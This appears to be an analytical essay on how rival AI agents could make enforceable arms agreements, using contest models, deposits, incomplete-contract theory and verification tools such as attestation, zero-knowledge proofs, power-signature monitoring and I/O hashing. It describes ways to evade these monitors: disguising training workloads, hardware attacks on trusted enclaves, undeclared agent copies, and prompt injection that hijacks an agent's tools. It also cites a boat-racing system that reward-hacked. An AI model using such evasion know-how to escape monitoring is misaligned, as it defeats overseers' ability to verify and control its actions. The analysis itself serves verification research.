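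A deposit can cover some of what the checks miss. With a promise of 4 guns each, q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the agents needed deposits of 45. If outside guns cost three times as much, the most a cheat can gain falls from 18 to about 4.7, and a deposit of 12 is enough. Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits and insurance as ways to share losses when one of their assumptions fails. They warn that an automatic penalty needs the same scrutiny as any other tool, since it too acts on records that may be wrong. Such errors are a serious problem for arms bought outside the Airlock, which has no record of them, so the penalty has to rely on reports from elsewhere.

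## What must be observed, and how it could be shown

An agent can arm with money or machines that its contract doesn't hold, and the contract then has to rely on reports from elsewhere. To support an agreement between two agents, those reports would have to establish four things about each of them:

1. which program it runs, including the instructions and tools its owner has given it
2. which resources it controls, such as money, computing power, passwords and data
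3. what it does with those resources
4. that its owner has no undeclared copy of the agent, and no undeclared machine or account, doing what the agreement forbids

The last claim is the hardest to prove because it requires showing that something does not exist. Anyone who holds an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run many copies of it at once. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an agent without tying it to particular hardware. Even such a tie shows only that a certain chip runs the agent, while another chip may be running a second copy.

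### Tools that are also weapons

A monitor that could see everything an agent owns would still have to decide what counts as arms. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, but states have managed to limit some of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and uses two features to explain why states could limit some and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets by looking when integration is high.

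Military and civilian nuclear work are hard to tell apart, but few facilities do either, so states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to tell apart from civilian technology, but that technology is used widely across militaries and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and find that attempts to control such technologies nearly always failed.

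The arms of AI agents probably belong in the dead zone too. The same chips can serve customers one minute and search a rival's software for flaws the next, and an inspector who examines them may see the owner's whole business. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so their findings cover cyber weapons but not computing power. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) judge computing power to be much more dual-use than fissile material.

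Users can move a technology out of the dead zone, or keep it out, by separating its military and civilian forms. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, in large part because military rockets were hard to tell from civilian ones. By the 1970s they kept missiles in underground silos at isolated ranges and launched spacecraft from visible sites above ground, and agreements followed. Two agents could similarly agree to run all their security testing on separate, declared machines.

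### How small a violation must a monitor catch?

The answer depends on how much an agent gains from the violations that a monitor misses. Suppose the prize is 100 and m = 1, both agents may keep g guns, and one of them hides x more. Compared with honest compliance, it gains

50x/(2g + x) − x

The first term is the increase in the cheat's expected winnings, and x is the cost of the hidden guns. A cheat that hides five guns gains 45 against an unarmed rival. If both agents may keep 10 guns, hiding five more gains the cheat only 5, because it then has 15 guns against 10 instead of 5 against none. Allowing the 10 guns makes cheating less profitable, but each agent nets 40 instead of 50 when both comply.

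| Guns each agent may keep | Each nets if both comply | Gain from 5 hidden guns | Fewest hidden guns that gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | just above 0 |
| 1 | 49 | 30.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 46 | 14.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 38 | 3.6 | no number is enough |

The last column shows how sensitive the monitor must be. If the agents can tolerate a temptation of 5, a ban on all arms requires a monitor that can detect the smallest fraction of a gun, while a cap of 10 requires one that can detect five guns. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) makes the same point about nuclear weapons. A state limited to a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than one limited to none, because a secret warhead changes the balance of power less.

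Any cap below 25 needs some monitoring, because an unwatched agent always gains a little by cheating, and if both cheat they drift back to 25 guns each. But with a cap of 10, cheating gains an agent at most 6.8, so the monitor can miss far more cheats than it could under a ban. If each agent has put up a deposit of 60 and there are no false reports, the monitor must catch at least 83% of cheats for a ban to hold, but only 12% for the cap to hold.

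None of this applies under Hirshleifer's difference form. With k at 0.04, five hidden guns against an unarmed rival bring in almost exactly what they cost. With k at 0.08, where peace without a contract breaks down, they bring a net gain of 4.9. The gain is the same if both agents already hold 10 guns, because only the difference between the two sides' guns matters. A permitted minimum of 10 guns would therefore cost each agent 10 without making cheating less attractive.

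Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a result that helps decide which form fits a given conflict. The difference form results if each side's performance is its guns plus an element of luck, and luck follows a particular bell-like distribution. The ratio form can result if luck multiplies the guns instead. An unarmed side then performs at zero however lucky it is, so a rival with a single gun beats it. The ratio form seems to fit better when an agent can take the resource only with a working attack on its rival's systems. Small cheats matter less when a poorly equipped agent still has some chance of winning.

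A permitted minimum is therefore easier to police than total disarmament when a few guns would be decisive against none and the monitor can count guns at least roughly. A ban is easier when luck already outweighs small differences in arms, or when arms come only in large, expensive units. If the cheapest useful weapon costs 50, hiding one from an unarmed rival gains nothing, and detecting any weapon proves a violation, so the monitor doesn't need to count.

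### Ledger records and oracles

A smart contract can read the ledger it runs on, so it needs no outside report of payments made there. If an agent pays a known seller of attack software, the ledger records the transfer and the agent can't erase it. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that blockchain users can open accounts without registering or identifying themselves. A monitor can therefore add up what one account has spent, but not what its owner has spent through other accounts. The ledger also doesn't record purchases the owner makes by bank transfer.

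The contract needs an oracle for facts outside the ledger. According to Allen and colleagues, an oracle guarantees that a given piece of data came from a given source. If a contract uses a certain website to check whether it is raining in New York, the oracle can ensure that the answer comes from that website, but the website may be wrong.

In an arms agreement, an oracle might relay a cloud company's bill for the chips an agent has rented. If the company has no stake in the dispute, the bill is decent evidence of what the agent rented from it, but poor evidence of what the agent did with the chips and no evidence of what it rented from other companies. Adding more oracles helps only if they have different sources, because five oracles that relay the same false bill are no better than one.

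### Remote attestation

To find out which program an agent runs, a rival could ask the agent's hardware. Many server processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the machine's own operator can't read or alter. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describe the main steps:

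1. When the program starts, the hardware measures it. The measurement is normally a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key derived from a secret inside the machine.
3. A verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, and that the measurement matches the program it expected.
4. Only then does the other party trust the machine with passwords, money or messages.

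NVIDIA has extended this scheme from ordinary processors to its AI chips, so a verifier can check both together. Attestation could help show that two agents with binding programs each run the code they disclosed, which the theorems about program equilibrium assume.

Attestation identifies code but does not show that it is harmless. A genuine copy of an attack program also passes the check. A verifier who has never studied the program learns only its fingerprint, a string of characters.

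Knowing an agent's code and model doesn't guarantee what it will do. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can produce different outputs from the same inputs. The inputs can also be hostile. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes how instructions hidden in a document can take over an agent's planning and redirect its tools to an attacker, while the program that the hardware measured at launch stays the same.

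Attestation also covers only what is inside the sealed area. Forough and colleagues explain that an agent's memory, tools and messages to other agents are often outside it, even when the model itself runs inside. They list combining the attestations of agents that delegate work to each other in a chain as an unsolved problem. An owner with one attested machine may also have others that no verifier knows about.

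### Attacks on the hardware

These limits would remain even if the hardware were secure, and researchers have found ways to attack it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, cites several attacks published in 2025 and 2026. BadRAM and Battering RAM exploit memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Battering RAM does this with a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory, and TEE.fail also uses a device on that connection. Another attack needs no physical access. It uses software to extract, from one generation of AMD's server processors, the seed of the key that signs attestation reports. Anyone who has that seed may be able to sign reports for a program that isn't running.

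Designers of attestation systems often exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider. *PAL*M* (2026), which would let an owner attest to properties of a large AI model, explicitly excludes attacks that use swapped chips or devices attached to the memory connection. This is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company and worries mainly about hackers, but much less so between rivals, because the agent's owner may keep the machine in its own building and have a lot to gain from tampering with it.

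*TEE Anchor* proposes to reduce the danger by having an organisation, as well as the manufacturer, endorse the machines. Two rivals would then need an organisation they both trust, which they lack under anarchy. They could instead inspect each other's machines, or place them in a building that both sides guard, but either arrangement gives the inspectors a close look at the hardware.

### Proofs of execution and audits

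Mathematics can replace some of the trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use such proofs to identify agents by their code. Their method relies on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and produces a proof of the run:

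1. The agent publishes a commitment to its program, a fingerprint that it can't later match to a different program.
2. It runs the program on some public inputs and some private ones.
3. The virtual machine turns the record of every step into a proof.
4. Anyone can use the proof and the published commitment to check that this program produced this output. The private inputs stay secret.

An agent could use such a proof to show that the choice of zero guns came from the disarmament rule it committed to, not from a similar-looking one. The rival wouldn't have to trust the agent's processor, because even a tampered processor has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false result. Allen and colleagues add that checking a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the computation.

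The proof covers only one run of one program, so it doesn't rule out that the agent ran a second program alongside it. The guarantee also depends on the inputs. Suppose an agent proves that its accounts contain no more than 4 units of spending on arms. If it left an account off the private list of inputs, it could have spent more than that even though the arithmetic is correct. The contract could require signed statements from banks and suppliers as inputs, but it would then rely on those sources, as an oracle does.

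An independent auditor judges whether a program is safe to trust by reading and testing its code, and signs a statement that names the code's hash. Attestation or an execution proof then shows that the agent runs code with the same hash. This fills a gap that Otsuka and colleagues find in model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models: nothing guarantees that the model in use is the one the card describes.

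The auditor still has to be right, and the hash has to cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour. An agent's instructions, tools and passwords can all change while its model stays the same, so a hash of the model alone would miss most ways of turning a peaceful agent into an armed one. A wider hash changes with every update, and each change requires a new audit. Audits, like proofs of disarmament, would be easier for a small program that controls the agent's access to money and tools than for the whole agent.

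### Watching how machines use their power

A monitor that doesn't trust the owner's hardware can measure it from outside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, try to detect secret training of large AI models from a data centre's electricity use. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a steady rhythm that answering users' questions doesn't produce.

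The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, and an owner who wants to hide training can disturb it on purpose. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method from sonar that tracks a drifting signal. In simulations where the owner hid nothing, it detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of the eight ways of hiding they then tried, only varying the amount of work in each cycle by extreme amounts worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, this way of hiding also required 93–267% more computing power to get an equally good model.

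A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day gives an honest owner about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the errors are independent. If the contract took the deposit at the first alarm, nearly a third of honest owners would lose their deposits within a year, so an alarm should lead to a closer look first.

Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on simulated data centres, and warn that other work with a regular cycle can also trigger detection. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current supplied to a real NVIDIA H200 chip, taken closer to the chip than a meter at the edge of a large facility can get. In other experiments that Kimpson and colleagues cite, a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Counters inside the chip reached 98%, but their accuracy fell to between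 43% and 87% on the hardest cases when the owner disguised the work.

The larger problem for an agreement between agents is that they can arm without training a model. An agent that looks for flaws in its rival's software is running a finished model, just as it does when it answers customers. A method that distinguishes training from ordinary use would probably classify both activities as ordinary use.

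Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the data instead, with a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of everything that passes, and the monitor keeps the hashes. Later, the monitor picks some at random, and the owner must produce the original data for checking in a secure facility. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because optical splitters let each side see for itself what passes between them.

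The monitor need not check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record 96% of the time. If the agreement can tolerate violations ten times as large, 320 checks give the same chance of detection, which is another advantage of a permitted minimum. But if a single decisive attack accounts for only one record in a million, 3,200 checks will find it just 0.3% of the time. Random checks are therefore suited to detecting arms that take a lot of computing to build, but would miss most of those that take little.

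The device is also meant to stop an owner from smuggling out the results of secret work, but it doesn't directly prevent the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone guards the building against hidden transmitters, and their design doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

### Machines that nobody declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared data centres with satellite images (including infrared ones, which can reveal heat), records from suppliers of specialised equipment, news reports, and inspections of suspicious sites. It also says these methods would probably struggle with well-hidden facilities, such as underwater ones, and with developers who spread their training over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it desirable to exempt small data centres from monitoring,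 but warns that this may not be possible because better algorithms make a given number of chips more capable and better methods of distributed training let developers combine small sites.

Both works are about governments that try to limit the largest AI systems, but the arms of a single agent could be far smaller. If a few rented chips are enough to break into a rival's account, satellites won't find them, and the agents have to make the agreement work without proof that no such chips exist. They can permit enough arms that a few hidden ones change little, or they can protect the resource so well that a small attack fails.

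### When inspection reveals weaknesses

Even if a monitor could find everything, the agents may not let it look. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason states so rarely limit their arms. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement must therefore be transparent enough to deter cheating, but not so transparent that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the peace.

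In their model, one state can try to arm in secret and the other can watch. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher notices it with probability τ. Let W be what the first state would gain by becoming armed, S the amount that a deal saves the two states together, and δ the value of a unit of payoff next period relative to one now. A deal can deter secret arming if

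δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλW − k

The left side is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance, weighted by the chance of losing it after an attempt to arm. The right side is the expected profit from the attempt. Suppose the resource yields 100 a period, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 5 and S is 15. The watcher must then notice at least 62% of failed attempts if success is worth 80, or at least 29% if it is worth 60.

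This inequality is the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a ceiling on τ, above which the watcher knows so much that it prefers to attack or to arm itself. If the ceiling is below the level needed for deterrence, no deal is possible. If inspection revealed only the arms themselves, there would be no ceiling, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always exist, however tempted the first state was to cheat.

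Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, so the great powers limited mainly large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside.

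Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This shows how important the cases are, but fear of inspection may have caused only part of that arming, since other obstacles were present too.

AI agents face the same conflict, because a rival that reads their code could learn where to attack. But software can confirm a single fact and reveal little else, which is an advantage over human inspectors. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that spending on arms was below 4 without listing the purchases. Cankaya and colleagues give the monitor hashes instead of data.

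But these discreet tools work only on declared machines. To look for undeclared ones, a monitor has to search the owner's buildings, accounts and suppliers, the kind of inspection that Iraq and Britain refused. Software may therefore ease the conflict between transparency and security where the agents cooperate, but do little to ease it when a monitor is searching for what they hide.

### Disclosure on condition

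An agent might accept inspection if it knew that its rival could not use the results against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can make such a condition binding. In its main example, two countries dispute some territory. The second country has an army that may be strong or weak, and a vulnerable point in one of two places. The first country knows neither the army's strength nor where the vulnerable point is.

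Suppose the first country gains 10 if it attacks the second country's weak point and loses 15 if it attacks the wrong place. If it doesn't know where the weak point is, an attack loses 2.5 on average, so it doesn't try one. If the second country is strong, it would like to prove this and get a better offer, but inspectors who measured its strength would also find the weak point, so it refuses inspection. If the first country then thinks the second is probably weak, they go to war, although both would have preferred a settlement.

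DiGiovanni and Clifton let each country submit a commitment device, a binding rule that depends on the other's device and controls both what it reveals and what it does:

1. Both submit their devices at the same time, before either reveals anything.
2. If the other's device is the agreed one, each device reveals its owner's secrets. The agreed device also commits its owner to the settlement, so the first country can't attack the weak point it has just learned about.
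3. If the other's device is different, the device reveals nothing to it and carries out a punishment instead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also required that no player could profit by lying about its secrets. They drop that condition because they assume that players can stay silent but cannot lie.

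The devices in the proof recognise only each other, like programs that cooperate only with exact copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program that judges others by what they do. It extends Oesterheld's method, in which programs simulate each other and cooperate outright with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit those occasions, but gains at most

u((1 − ε)^(−2) − 1)

where u is the highest payoff in the game. With u at 100, the limit is about 2 if ε is 0.01 and about 23 if ε is 0.1. The programs must also share a source of random numbers, so that they all cooperate outright at the same moment.

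This partly solves the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. It removes the danger that openness invites an attack, as long as the commitment not to attack covers everything the rival could attack with. Each agent must also show that the code it shared governs what it does, and must share that code without giving away the secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only what the devices allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's AI systems and human institutions lack the transparency and the ability to commit that such agreements require, and that developers working separately may build devices that can't recognise each other as trustworthy.

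The model also relies heavily on the assumption that nobody can reveal anything false. An agent can prove that it has a certain weapon by showing it, but proving that it has no others would require a complete search, which none of the tools here provides. The secrets in the model are also facts that exist before the agents commit, such as the strength of an army. An agent that truthfully discloses everything can still rent a machine the next day, unless its device also controls that decision.

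## What an incomplete agreement leaves open

Even if two agents could watch each other perfectly, a program would enforce only the terms they had written. What economists call a complete contingent contract would settle what each party does and receives for every action and every state of the world, but hardly anyone manages to write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons, and several of them apply to arms agreements.

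Sometimes an agreement leaves out an action because nobody foresaw it. An agreement signed today can't list a way of breaking into a rival's systems that someone discovers next year. In other cases, both agents see the action, but neither can prove it to whoever enforces the agreement. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. For example, an agent may know from experience that its rival's new "research tool" is meant for attacks, but have no evidence that a smart contract could read.

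The parties may also be able to describe an action but decide that describing it isn't worthwhile. Disarmament saves the two agents 50 between them. If describing, testing and arguing over each tool takes 0.1 from that saving, a list of 500 tools uses it all up.

Some gaps are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention parties that keep quiet about a missing term because raising it would reveal private information. This seems likely in agreements to limit arming. An agent that has found a flaw in software both sides use won't propose a ban on exploiting it, because its rival would then know where to look.

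*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) gave the theory one of its standard models. A buyer and a seller sign a contract before they know what the goods will be worth or cost to make. Later they both learn these figures, but a court can see only whether they traded. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) describes how the two then send each other new offers, with one price if they trade and another if they don't. If neither accepts a new offer, the old terms apply. Parties to an arms agreement similarly sign, learn about weapons they hadn't thought of, and bargain again, with the old terms still in force if they can't agree on new ones.

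### Terms that nobody wrote down

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use this theory to explain why AI systems misbehave. The reward that designers set for a system is like a contract and is incomplete for similar reasons. OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

People cope with incomplete contracts better than this. In another of their examples, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, while a worker paid only for moving boxes will walk round it. She knows a court might make her pay for the vase, her employer might dismiss her and others would think badly of her, so she treats "don't break things" as part of the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need similar help from outside norms and institutions. Two agents under anarchy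 have no court to supply the missing terms, and they may not share any norms either.

Smart contracts are meant to work without a court's help. Holden and Malani give the example of a seller who must deliver a widget on Friday or pay 150 dollars. On Tuesday, a hurricane destroys the seller's factory. A court might excuse the seller, but a program that doesn't mention hurricanes collects the money. Holden and Malani count this as an advantage, because the parties can simulate the program beforehand and see exactly what it will do. This helps honest parties, but an agent looking for a gap in an arms agreement can run the same simulations.

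### Do the agents need a list?

In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected that unforeseen contingencies need not matter. People who can't describe what will happen may still know how much they could gain or lose from it. They can write the contract in terms of gains and losses, and fill in the physical details once they know them. Two agents could forbid anything that raises its owner's chance of winning, without naming specific weapons. When a new tool appeared, each agent would report whether it was a weapon.

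The contract then has to make the agents report honestly. Maskin proposed a simple method in 1977. Both agents report at the same time. If their reports match, the contract accepts them, and if not, both agents pay a large fine to a third party. Suppose the fine is 60, and an agent loses 50 if the contract accepts that it has a weapon. If its rival truthfully reports the weapon, the agent loses less by admitting it than by denying it.

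But two matching lies also avoid the fine. A rival that has visibly committed to always reporting a weapon can force the owner of a harmless tool to confess falsely, because the owner loses 50 by confessing and 60 by telling the truth.

Moore and Rafael Repullo dealt with matching lies in 1988 by adding more stages. Holden and Malani illustrate their method with invented figures for a sale of glass from Corning to Apple. The glass is worth either 40 or 32 to Apple, which is supposed to pay what it is worth. Both firms know the value, but a court doesn't. If the glass costs Corning 10 to make, the method works as follows:

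1. Apple states the value. If it states 40, it pays 40.
2. If it states 32 and Corning doesn't challenge this, it pays 32.
3. If Corning challenges, Apple pays a fine of 30 to a third party and may buy the glass for 22.
4. If Apple buys at that price, Corning receives 30 from the third party. If Apple refuses, Corning pays 30, and the two bargain over the glass as equals.

Apple accepts the offer in step 3 only if it lied. If the glass is worth 40 to Apple, buying at that price gains it 18, compared with 15 from bargaining. If the glass is worth 32, buying gains it 10, compared with 11 from bargaining. Corning therefore challenges Apple only when Apple has lied, and Apple has no reason to lie.

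Critics of Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties can renegotiate. A fine paid to a third party is money they both lose, so once it falls due, they would rather cancel it and share the money. If they expect to do so, the fine doesn't deter either of them.

Within limits, code answers the objection from renegotiation better than a paper contract does. Holden and Malani suggest a smart contract that sends the fine to randomly generated accounts and publishes the keys, so anyone on the network can take the money. Neither the parties nor a court can reverse the payment. The parties could still return the money to each other through a side deal, so the program would need access to their accounts and messages to detect one.

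It doesn't remove a second difficulty, which is that these methods assume both parties know the facts and agree on them. Philippe Aghion and co-authors showed in 2012 that if the two honestly disagree even slightly, truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium in three-stage methods such as Moore and Repullo's. According to Holden and Malani, a later experiment found that performance worsened in proportion to the difference in what the participants knew. Rivals may honestly disagree a good deal about whether a tool is a weapon, and one may not know the tool exists, so in practice they will probably need a list of what counts as a weapon.

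### When a ban moves the arms elsewhere

An agent that still wants to arm will look for a weapon that isn't on the list. Suppose a ban leads both agents to switch to guns that cost c each instead of 1. Each agent now buys guns until one more adds c to its expected winnings. When both have the same number, the condition is mV/4G = c, which gives

cG = mV/4

The left side is what each agent spends, and the right side doesn't depend on the price. If guns cost three times as much, each agent buys a third as many and spends the same, because under the ratio form winning depends only on the ratio of the two agents' guns. The table shows the results for a prize of 100.

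| Weapon available to both agents | Guns each buys | Each spends | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: price 1, m = 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Price 3, m = 1 | 8.3 | 25 | 25 |
| Price 3, m = 0.5 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Price 3, m = 1.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

A ban that drives both agents to the same substitute therefore saves resources only if it makes conflict less decisive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report one derivation of the ratio form in which m is higher when luck matters less. By that reasoning, the agents gain most by banning reliable weapons and leaving erratic ones. If they ban a crude weapon and switch to a precise one, they can end up worse off than with no agreement, as in the last row.

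Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect what the tests don't measure. A fixed salary may work better, even though scores are easy to measure. Likewise, it may be better to allow a weapon that is easy to count if a ban would lead agents to replace it with a more decisive one that is hard to count. A strict limit on computing power, for example, could lead agents to hoard unpublished software flaws instead.

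The agents can sometimes do better with a cap than with a ban. Suppose listed guns cost 1 and unlisted guns cost 2, but they otherwise work the same way. If the agreement bans listed guns, each agent buys 12.5 unlisted guns for 25. If it caps listed guns at 5 per agent, each agent adds 7.5 unlisted guns and spends 20 in total. If the cap is 12.5, each agent spends only 12.5, and the cap holds without a deposit, as it did when guns from outside the Airlock cost twice as much.

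The price of guns matters more under Hirshleifer's difference form. When k is 0.08, an agent's first gun is worth about 2, so neither agent arms if a ban raises the price from 1 to 2.

A ban can also affect the agents differently. Suppose agent A can still buy guns for 1 each after the ban, but agent B has to pay 3. At m = 1, each agent spends 18.75. A gets three times as many guns, so it wins 75% of the time and nets 56.25, while B nets 6.25. The ban saves the two agents 12.5 between them, but B is much worse off than before. A does better than under complete disarmament, where it would net 50. An agent that already has a good substitute for the banned weapons therefore has reason to argue for a short list of them.

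### Fighting now to avoid arming later

Gaps in an agreement can also lead to war. In a model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas first developed in 2000, agents know everything relevant but fight because they can't make a binding agreement about future arms. The model therefore doesn't rely on misjudgement or on secrets that each side keeps about its strength, which economists often use to explain war.

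The model has two periods, each with a resource worth V. In each period, the agents first arm and then either fight or divide the resource by the surplus rule. A war in the first period leaves a fraction φ of the resource in each period and permanently eliminates the loser. The agents can make a short-term deal, because both are armed when they make it and each receives its share immediately. They can't make a long-term deal to limit arms, because nothing would stop either of them from arming again in the second period. They weight the second period by λ, which is 1 if they value it as much as the first.

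In the second period, the agents have no future to fight over, so they settle. Each buys φmV/4 guns first, which leaves them V − φmV/2 between them. If they also settle in the first period, the two periods together are worth

V + λ(V − φmV/2)

to the pair, without counting the guns they have already bought. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes what survives of both periods and doesn't need to arm again. The total is then

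(1 + λ)φV

Since they are equally armed, each agent expects half of the total in either case. They prefer war if the second total is larger, which is the case when

φ > (1 + λ)/(1 + λ + λm/2)

With λ = m = 1, this gives 2/2.5, the threshold of 80% mentioned earlier. The table shows the totals for V = 100.

| Fraction that survives war (φ) | Arms each buys later | Total if they settle | Total if they fight |
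|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17.5 | 165 | 140 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 155 | 180 |

At φ = 0.9, war destroys 20 over the two periods, while the agents would spend 45 on arms in the second period if they settled. Agents that care less about the future gain less from avoiding that spending, so the threshold for φ rises to about 0.86 when λ is 0.5.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas don't consider an enforceable pact, but it is easy to add one as an illustration. Suppose a program can prevent a share s of the arming in the second period and changes nothing else. The threshold becomes

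(1 + λ)/(1 + λ + (1 − s)λm/2)

With λ = m = 1, a pact that prevents half of the later arming raises the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.89. If φ is 0.85, the agents would fight without the pact, because war is worth 170 to them and settling is worth 157.5. With the pact, settling is worth almost 179, so they would settle. A complete pact raises the threshold to 1, which removes the motive for war because the share of the resource that survives cannot exceed 1.

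The pact has to be more complete when a war would be less destructive. At φ = 0.95, it must prevent at least 79% of later arming. A pact that moves the agents to an equally decisive substitute doesn't help, because they spend as much as before and the threshold stays at 0.8. If the substitute has m = 0.5, they spend half as much, and the threshold again rises to about 0.89.

The motive for war also depends on how long a victory lasts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that this motive can exist even if the loser survives, as long as it is weak enough afterwards. But a losing AI agent's owner might restore it from a backup at full strength. The winner would then have to arm again and share what was left of the resource. At φ = 0.9, the agents still prefer war unless the loser has at least a 62% chance of being restored.

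Trade can make settlement more attractive. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019), in *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace*, study two countries that can trade with each other only if they settle. The countries can't commit to a future division, so they must arm and renegotiate in every period. This armed peace is still stable if the gains from trade are large enough. In the example with φ = 0.9, if the pair armed as much as before, trade worth a combined 15 per period would bring the value of settling to 185, compared with 180 for war.

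If the gains from trade are smaller, Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that peace may be stable only between countries with very unequal resources. Countries with equal resources arm most heavily, so they save the most by fighting. War remains an equilibrium in their model even when both countries would do better to settle. Two AI agents that regularly buy services from each other may therefore manage with a weaker pact than two that interact only over the contested resource, but trade alone doesn't guarantee peace.

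### Changing an agreement that runs as code

A pact has to last to prevent later arming. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is that someone will invent a weapon it doesn't cover and that the agents will want to change the terms.

Changes to a contract can be fair or extortionate, and courts have trouble telling the difference. Holden and Malani discuss a case from the early 1900s, in which a company hired fishermen in San Francisco to catch salmon in Alaska for 50 dollars each, plus two cents a fish. When they arrived, the fishermen refused to work for less than 100 dollars plus the two cents, and the company agreed. One court upheld the new terms, but an appeal court rejected them. The fishermen may have found the job harder than they expected, since there is some evidence that they thought the company's nets were inadequate. Or they may have taken advantage of the company's difficulty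 in replacing them, a tactic economists call hold-up.

An agent that has given up its arms is also vulnerable to hold-up, because a rival that can rearm faster can demand better terms. Code that nobody can change protects the agent from such demands, but it also prevents the agents from adding a new weapon to the agreement's list. Holden and Malani advise parties to lock their terms completely only if they expect hold-up to do them more harm than inflexibility.

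The agents could allow changes by joint consent, but then either could veto a ban on a new weapon, which helps an agent that finds one. Suppose A finds a weapon and this leads to the unequal contest described earlier, where A nets 56.25 and B nets 6.25. If they instead agree to ban the weapon and don't arm, they have 100 to divide, which is 37.5 more than their combined net from the contest. If they split this gain equally, A gets 75 and B gets 25, so A has increased its share by 25 without using the weapon.

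Both agents can see this in advance, so they will compete to find new weapons. The agent that finds one gets 50 more than the other. If the search works like the basic contest with m = 1, each agent spends 12.5 on it, half of what it would have spent on arms without the pact.

Joint consent also weakens deposits. If the contract is about to destroy a cheating agent's deposit, both agents would rather change the terms and share the money. If they split it equally, the cheating agent loses only half, so the deposit has to be twice as large to deter cheating. The agents can prevent this by making the penalty impossible to change, but then they can't forgive honest mistakes. Holden and Malani describe a firm that is allowed only one offer and sends a draft by accident. The program can't let it withdraw the draft, because a firm could then withdraw any offer it regretted by calling it a draft.

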